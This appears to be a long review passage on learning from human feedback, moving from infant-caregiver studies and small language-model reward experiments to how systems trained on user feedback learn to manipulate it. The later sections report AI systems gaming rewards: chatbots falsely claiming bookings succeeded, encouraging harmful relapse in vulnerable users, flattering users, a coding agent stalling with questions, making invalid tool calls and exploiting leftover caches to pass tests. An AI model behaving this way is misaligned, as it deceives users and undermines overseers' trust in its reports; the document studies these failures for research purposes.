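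*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. It allowed only −1, 0 or 1 as feedback, which keeps the direction of the judgement but not its strength. Because people need time to react, it also had to match feedback to the earlier action it was about. The original COACH assumed a delay of 0.2 seconds, while a delay of just over a second worked in the 2019 study's task.

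Both algorithms are now mainly of historical interest. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH could behave sub-optimally even when people gave exactly the advantage feedback it assumes. They proved that a modified version converges with that kind of feedback and with two other kinds. Language model developers meanwhile turned to comparisons. The idea behind COACH closely resembles the regret rule that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested, except that the regret rule measures a decision against the best possible play instead of the learner's usual play.

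### When the caregiver leaves

Neither algorithm explains how the daughter in the example could apply her father's wishes to situations he never commented on. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models this ability with a program that learns to reproduce the caregiver's rewards for itself.

The learner moves around a small grid with three obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 points for reaching a green square. After 6,000 attempts, the caregiver leaves. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the square, because moving still loses points and reaching the square no longer earns any.

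A second learner also trained a network to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the action. After the caregiver left, this network supplied the rewards, and the learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver stayed. In another test, the caregiver was present only while the grid had one obstacle. The learner then practised on grids with five obstacles, using the network's predicted rewards, and did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its score did not differ significantly from that of a learner that received real rewards on the harder grids.

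The new, harder grids provide more useful evidence because the internal rewards allowed the learner to improve on them without supervision. On the original grids, a learner would also have kept its behaviour if it had just stopped learning when the caregiver left.

When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the network only a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal rewards kept rising after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the network mistakenly scored highly, much like the pacing dog. The network is in effect a reward model, so learning a caregiver's values this way carries the same risk of reward hacking as RLHF.

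### What a live caregiver adds

The caregiver in this model can only give a number, while real caregivers also talk, point and notice what a child is looking at. Much of this happens during joint attention. For example, a parent who names a toy while they are both looking at it helps the child work out what the word refers to.

Caregivers also adjust how they communicate. Many speak to infants in a higher and more variable pitch, with shorter sentences, simpler words and more repetition. They exaggerate their movements when showing how an object works. Their gestures start simple and become more complex as the child grows.

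For *Infant-directed communication*, Kosie and Lew-Williams (2024) recorded ten minutes of play at home between 44 caregivers and children aged 18 to 24 months. More than 60% of the speech came with at least one other cue, such as a gesture, a touch or a facial expression. Caregivers combined more cues when the child had just gestured or made a sound, and with children who knew fewer words. The families were mostly white, middle-class and English-speaking, and the study did not measure what the children learned from these cues.

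The timing of a reply can affect learning. The review *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling with particular sounds. Infants began to use the same sound patterns when the replies came straight after their own babbling, but not when the replies were out of step with it.

#### Mandarin in person and on video

The best-known comparison of live and recorded speech is *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003). Young infants can tell apart the speech sounds of any language, but between 6 and 12 months they get worse at hearing foreign distinctions. Kuhl and colleagues tested whether nine-month-old American infants could regain the ability to distinguish two Mandarin consonants. One group attended twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, in which native Mandarin speakers read to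 them and played with toys. Other infants had similar sessions in English, or watched or listened to recordings of the Mandarin speakers.

In the test, infants had to turn their heads when one consonant changed to the other. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Observers also rated the infants' attention during the sessions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Sessions | Infants tested | Correct responses | Attention |
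|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers in the room | 10 | 65.7% | 3.5 |
| English speakers in the room | 11 | 56.7% | 3.6 |
| Mandarin speakers on video | 15 | Not significantly different from the English group | 2.8 |
| Mandarin speakers, sound only | 13 | Not significantly different from the English group | 1.5 |

After five hours of live Mandarin, the infants did about as well as infants raised in Taiwan. Those who had only recordings learned nothing measurable, even though they heard more syllables on average (about 50,000, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions).

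The experiment doesn't show which feature of a live speaker mattered, because a live speaker is physically present, reacts to the infant and holds its attention better, and all three changed at once. The groups were also small, and the live and recorded conditions were separate experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign infants between them.

Kuhl and colleagues point out that the speakers often looked at the toy or picture they were talking about, and that infants of this age follow a speaker's gaze. They also compare the infants with songbirds. White-crowned sparrows reject another species' song on tape but learn it from a live bird, and young birds can learn songs from recordings if they press a key to play them. The key-pressing result suggests that control over what they hear may matter even without a companion.

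Infants can sometimes learn without a live partner. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes infants who got better at telling apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and others who regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home. Speech sounds in fluent conversation may be harder to pick out than faces or rhythms.

#### Separating responsiveness from presence

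In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) varied responsiveness and physical presence separately. A speaker, either in the room or on a screen, taught 176 toddlers a made-up word for an object hidden in a bucket. In the responsive versions, she used the child's name and waited if the child became distracted, while in the others she followed a fixed script. The children then had to choose the named object four times, so guessing would give an average score of 2.

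| Speaker | Children aged 24 months | Children aged 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 (above chance) | 3.09 (above chance) |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 (above chance) |
| On video, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On video, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Presence made a significant difference for the older children, but responsiveness did not. The younger children learned above chance only when presence and responsiveness were combined, but the differences between the four conditions were not significant. With 22 children in each cell, a moderate effect of responsiveness could easily have gone undetected.

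Attention does not seem to explain these results, because children who watched for longer did not learn the word any better. Troseth and colleagues write that the younger children paid more attention to the live speaker, but their averages show that these children attended to live speakers 82 to 88% of the time and to video 96% of the time.

The children who saw the video also had a harder task, since they had to connect a flat image with a solid object, and they had no experience of video calls. Earlier studies in which toddlers learned from video calls gave them more preparation. In one, the person on the screen talked and played with each two-year-old for five minutes, then told the child where to find a hidden object. The children used this information about as well as when someone in the room gave it. Other studies repeated each word 12 or 18 times, or had a parent or other adult sit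 beside the child and respond to the speaker.

Responsiveness therefore seems able to help children learn from a person on a screen, but it may not be enough if they don't understand that the person can see and hear them. A robot has a similar problem if it treats someone's actions as teaching when that person isn't trying to teach it.

Evidence from home life supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Narrowing Perceptual Sensitivity to the Native Language in Infancy* found that six-month-olds had already specialized in the sounds of their own language if they and their mothers responded closely to each other. These infants looked at the test materials for about as long as the others did, so a difference in attention is unlikely to explain the result. But the study did not control how responsive the mothers were, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

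### Language models that learn from caregivers' reactions

Researchers can't easily change a child's environment for an experiment, but they can train a small language model on the speech children hear and then add one kind of feedback at a time. Several studies have done this since 2025, mostly to test whether feedback helps with grammar.

Researchers usually measure a language model's grammar in two ways. They test it on pairs of sentences with one small difference, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and check whether it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. They also have the model produce its own sentences and count how many are grammatical.

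#### Rewarding a model for being understood

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, had one model summarize a passage for another, which then had to answer a question using only the summary. The first model received a reward when the answer was right, minus a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) · accuracy of the answer − λ · (length of summary / length of passage)

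Here λ sets how much brevity counts. The model could copy the whole passage if there were no length penalty, but with the penalty it began leaving out words such as "the" and "of" and became worse at recognizing grammatical sentences. A different penalty, based on how surprising the summary was to the listening model, avoided this but did not improve grammar. Ungrammatical messages made the listener's answers worse, so the reward contained some information about grammar, but too little for the model to learn grammar from in these experiments.

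In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model on about 725,000 words of parents' speech to infants. The model then conversed with Google's Gemini, which played a parent and, under a separate prompt, rated how understandable each reply was. The small model's replies became more intelligible and more like a real child's, but showed no consistent gains in grammar or word meaning. This is unsurprising, since Gemini's instructions allowed high ratings for ungrammatical replies. Gemini also provided both the training rewards and the final intelligibility scores, so part of the improvement in intelligibility may reflect biases in Gemini's ratings.

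Training on replies can also improve conversation without improving grammar. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) used DPO to teach a small model to prefer a child's real reply over a random one. Its accuracy on new examples rose from 64% to 68%. Four versions of reinforcement learning with other rewards lowered accuracy slightly, and neither approach improved grammar. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) reports that a small model improved more with preference feedback that kept it close to a stronger teacher than with a fixed set of the teacher's demonstrations.

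#### Four kinds of caregiver reaction

Those studies used invented rewards or replies from other models. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, 2026) instead used real caregivers' reactions from CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed conversations with children. For each kind of reaction, they trained a reward model to predict from a child's sentence how favourably a caregiver would react. They then used each reward model to train small language models that had already learned from up to 10 million words of caregivers' speech.

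The table shows, in percentage points, how each reward changed the probability that a sentence the model produced was grammatical. The columns give the amount of text the model had learned from beforehand.

| Favourable reaction | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence structure ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Not asking for clarification ("What?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
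| Acknowledging what the child said ("Yeah") | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Showing warmth ("That's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Adults reuse a child's correct sentence structures more readily than incorrect ones, and they ask "What?" more often when a sentence is garbled. Both reactions contain information about grammar, even if the adult isn't trying to teach it. Warm praise made the models' sentences longer but less grammatical. A parent delighted that a child has spotted a dog probably doesn't care how the child phrased it.

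A plausible explanation for the result on staying on topic is that caregivers often repeat a child's faulty sentence in correct form, which continues the topic. A reward based only on topic may then reinforce the faulty sentence. The model receives only this reward, as a number, without the corrected sentence that the child hears.

None of these rewards reliably improved the models' choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An artificial reward that directly targeted errors did, so the training method could teach grammar. The caregivers' reactions may have made the models favour constructions they already produced correctly, without teaching them new rules. Liu and colleagues caution that the standard tests cover only some of the errors children make, and that more targeted tests might find an effect.

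The caregivers were also reacting to children, not to the models, which received only a reward model's prediction of how a caregiver might have reacted to their sentences. Training on predicted reactions isolates the information in caregivers' reactions but leaves out the adjustments a caregiver would make for a particular learner. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the call for papers for a workshop on training models with child-sized amounts of text, proposes a similar reward model as a starting point for work on interaction.

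### Where the comparison with children fails

*LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) describes RLHF as an idealized form of the feedback children receive. It compares two GPT-3 models, one with RLHF and one without, on sentences such as "The dog who ate the cakes is/are", in which people often pick the wrong verb because of the plural noun just before it. The error pattern of the model without RLHF had almost no correlation with the human pattern (−0.04). The RLHF model's errors were more like people's.

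The effect is interesting, but it is weak evidence about how anyone learns language. OpenAI did not describe every difference between the two models, so RLHF may not be the only cause. Both models had also learned to write fluently before any feedback. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues acknowledge that such models receive much more text than children do. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, while Stöpler and colleagues estimate that most children encounter no more than 100 million words by the age of 12. Feedback to a large language model mostly selects among things it can already say, whereas an infant needs help even to hear the difference between two consonants.

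The infant studies also concern a different kind of learning, since Kuhl and colleagues tested whether infants learned the sounds of a language, not what the speaker wanted. Their results are a reason to test whether live interaction helps machines learn preferences, but they don't show whether it does. If a live speaker helps infants mainly by holding their attention, that benefit would not carry over to machines, which don't get bored by recordings.

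The caregiver's knowledge of the child is harder to replace. Parents know which words their child used yesterday, and they can be pleased today by a sentence they would correct in a year. A paid annotator usually has no such history with the model, so it would make little sense to apply COACH's interpretation of praise to the annotator's feedback. Asking annotators to compare two answers avoids this problem, because both answers are on the screen, but it also prevents them from tailoring their feedback to what the model is ready to learn.

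## When the system can influence the feedback it learns from

The main argument against interactive learning is that if a system's behaviour affects how people respond, reinforcement learning may teach it to change their responses instead of serving them better. Recorded feedback does not have this drawback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced a simple case in simulation. A chatbot tries to book a flight, but its booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training on those ratings, it mostly did one of three other things:

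- It carried on as if it had not tried to book yet, for example by asking for more details. This avoided an occasion for criticism.
- It told users that the booking had gone through. This pleased them by misleading them.
- It tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This could change what they wanted.

In the first case, the system gets no feedback on its failure. In the second, the feedback is based on a false belief. In the third, the feedback is honest but reflects a preference the system has changed. A safeguard against one of these problems may do nothing to prevent the others.

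### Rigging a learning process

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines what it means for a system to influence what it learns. It treats a learning process as a rule that takes everything the system did and observed during a task and assigns a probability to each possible reward function.

A learning process is unriggable if the system can't steer it on average. Whatever policy the system follows, it should expect to end up with the same reward function:

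Σ P(h | π) · R̄(h) is the same for every policy π

Here h is a complete record of actions and observations, and P(h | π) is the probability of that record under policy π. R̄(h) is the average of the reward functions that remain possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. The condition must also hold from any point partway through the task. If the condition fails, the process is riggable.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system's actions can reveal but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be manipulated.

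Armstrong and colleagues' example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. In their simulation, an agent moves around a small grid. Reaching a pile of money earns 10 points if banking is the right career, and reaching a stethoscope earns 1 point if medicine is. Each move subtracts 0.1 points. The father is next to the starting square, and the mother is two squares away. Until the agent asks one of them, it treats both careers as equally likely to be right. It knows in advance how likely each answer is. The last column counts the mother's answer as correct.

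| What the parents would say | Learning process | What the agent does | Agent's own estimate of its reward | Reward by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
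| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows both answers, so asking teaches it nothing. It walks to the mother only because her answer means it will be scored on the easier career, and the detour loses 0.4 points. In the second row, it avoids a question whose answer would lower its score. In the third, asking the father favours neither career on average, but he is nearer, and the agent follows his answer even though he disagrees with the mother half the time.

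Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the answer that people would have given if the system had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling a system to pursue whatever goal somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the system on. The system could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would gain nothing by doing so. In the grid, an agent that learned this way, with walking to the mother as the default policy, earned 9.9, 0.9, 5.0 and 5.2 points in the four rows.

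Preventing this influence requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including whose answer counts and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system runs. Ruling out influence therefore also removes some of what makes interaction useful. For example, an owner may not think to mention that the rug matters until they see a robot walk across it.

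### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, accepts the risk of influence and repairs the faults as they appear. It first tried live training on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

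0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they gave it as many opportunities as before, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%. Here the designers wanted the model to avoid criticism by staying silent.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle that takes about five hours:

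1. Programmers use the current version of Composer, and Cursor's software records how they react.
2. Cursor converts these interactions, which run to billions of tokens, into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version for serious regressions, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

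In a live comparison, the training made Composer 1.5's edits persist in the codebase 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures may overlap with the rewards used in training. A model could also raise its persistence rate by attempting only safe edits, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean better edits.

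One of the two faults Cursor disclosed was of this kind. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than attempting a risky edit. Suppose a successful edit earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success is then worth −0.2, so asking is better however many questions the model has already asked. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate of editing, which would otherwise have fallen steeply. It did not publish the new formula.

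The other fault involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and treating them as failures.

Both faults gave the model a way to avoid negative feedback. A reward of zero for doing nothing suited Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. It did not suit Composer, because a user who has asked for an edit still needs it if the model does nothing.

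### From simulated approval to real users

The booking chatbot was one of four simulations that Williams and colleagues ran in 2024. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and repeatedly trained it on the conversations that simulated users rated highest and lowest. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Other versions left out the risks of harmful actions or agreed with extreme political views.

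In the therapy simulation, the researchers then made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from the descriptions it received and gave them that encouragement, but it still gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

These results show that a simple training method can find a small vulnerable group without anybody intending it to. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the results don't measure how often this would happen with real people.

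Later evidence from real users shows milder versions of the problem. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. They trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on at least a million live prompts each.

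| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that put the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

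#### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the case does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

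Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

### When users can notice the harm

Cursor argues that live training also makes gaming harder to get away with, because programmers with work to finish will object when the model cheats, whereas cheating on a fixed benchmark only raises its score. Those objections then alert Cursor to a problem that needs fixing.

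Cursor's own experience with fixed tests supports the first half of this argument. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase, and automatic tests supplied the reward. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these shortcuts through automated monitoring, not user complaints.

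The second half depends on what users can see, and when. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By then a programmer may have noticed that the code doesn't run, but a security flaw could go unnoticed for months. Even the excess of clarifying questions was found through monitoring. Each question may have seemed reasonable to the programmer who received it, and the trend was visible only across many conversations.

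Jackson, Trapani and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is true by definition, but the premise rules out gaming, which is possible only where the reward differs from what users want.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide evidence on which harms users notice. They examined over 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that did not reflect their own values. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average.

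In conversations with signs that the harm had already happened, ratings were well below average when people had made judgements or taken actions that went against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. The low ratings are partly circular, because expressions of regret were often among the signs of harm. The high ratings are more informative, because they suggest people may approve of being misled as long as they don't realize it. Similarly, simulated customers sincerely thanked an agent for work it had not done.

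The ratings covered whole conversations, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs was also rare, appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

### Waiting for the outcome

If people notice harm late, developers can ask for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using an AI judge in place of customers. The judge compared conversations for one version as soon as they ended, and for the other only after a language model had simulated what the customer bought and whether it met their needs. Two hundred people then each used one of the two chatbots to shop for an item that met a given requirement, such as 8K resolution.

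| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once people knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value was −1 if the item didn't meet the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and higher for cheaper items that met it. People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Delaying feedback until then removes the incentive to mislead, because a false claim about a television's resolution doesn't change its resolution.

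This works when there is a clear outcome to check, but some delayed outcomes are also easy to game. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A common proxy is whether users return. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied return visits to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI.

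In simulated conversations, researchers chose among possible replies by predicting how users would react. Using a mixture of 26 signals clearly increased predicted return visits, and choosing replies only by how likely users were to agree produced 95% of that increase. Selecting for agreement or similar goals also led the simulated users to write less and mention less distress, which could be mistaken for an improvement in their wellbeing. A model trained on the mixture later increased actual return visits in a live test. This is good evidence that the method affects behaviour, but people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it.

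### Freezing the reward model

Another safeguard is to collect the feedback first and leave the reward model unchanged while the policy trains. The policy then can't alter the feedback, but it can still exploit the feedback's flaws. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that flattery comes from the preferences people express, not from a failure to model them. If so, a reward model that fitted those preferences perfectly would still reward flattery.

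Meta's chatbot is a practical example, because its reward model had learned from recorded heart reactions. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in real heart reactions. Training the chatbot on these predictions produced more hearts, but hearts were a poor measure of how much the chatbot helped.

Williams and colleagues point out one advantage of labels from paid annotators, which is that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and so can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers by using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite harmful deference to the AI. The share of harmful answers changed little, so the reward model was less of a problem than users' ratings would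 suggest, but it offered little protection.

Freezing the reward model has a different weakness when people's wishes change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. If the system counts his reactions as they occur, his total is 0 after two exposures and 100 after three. By this measure, converting him is the best policy whenever there are more than two rounds.

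A reward model frozen at the start would leave Bob alone. But if the designers had measured his wishes after he became a believer, the same method would keep him a believer, even if he later lost interest. A frozen goal can also require changing the person. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life.

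Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users can change. Each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. One allows influence only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI system, and in Bob's case this permits the system only to do nothing.

The example also shows a drawback of waiting for outcomes. Converting Bob raises the system's total reward over three rounds but not over one or two, so a system that plans further ahead has more reason to change people. Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later.

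### Testing on what training did not use

Developers can also use held-out evaluations, which are tests whose results do not feed into training. These can detect gaming by any of the three routes, but only if they measure the right thing. The GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's tests, but none of the tests that could block its release measured flattery. OpenAI has since added such tests and now treats problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release.

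Even relevant tests may miss harmful behaviour. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no change in Williams and colleagues' harmful models, especially when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy simulation. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking simulation, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

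Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's responses to the kinds of users it was trained with, since its harmful behaviour may depend on cues that are missing from general tests. Reading the conversations can also reveal problems that don't show up in a score. One of Zhu and colleagues' training methods produced a model that scored high on predicted return visits, but its replies had become a repeated filler token.

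Such checks take time. OpenAI needed about two days of full public use to conclude that the GPT-4o update was a problem. At Cursor's fastest pace, a company could release nine more versions in that time.
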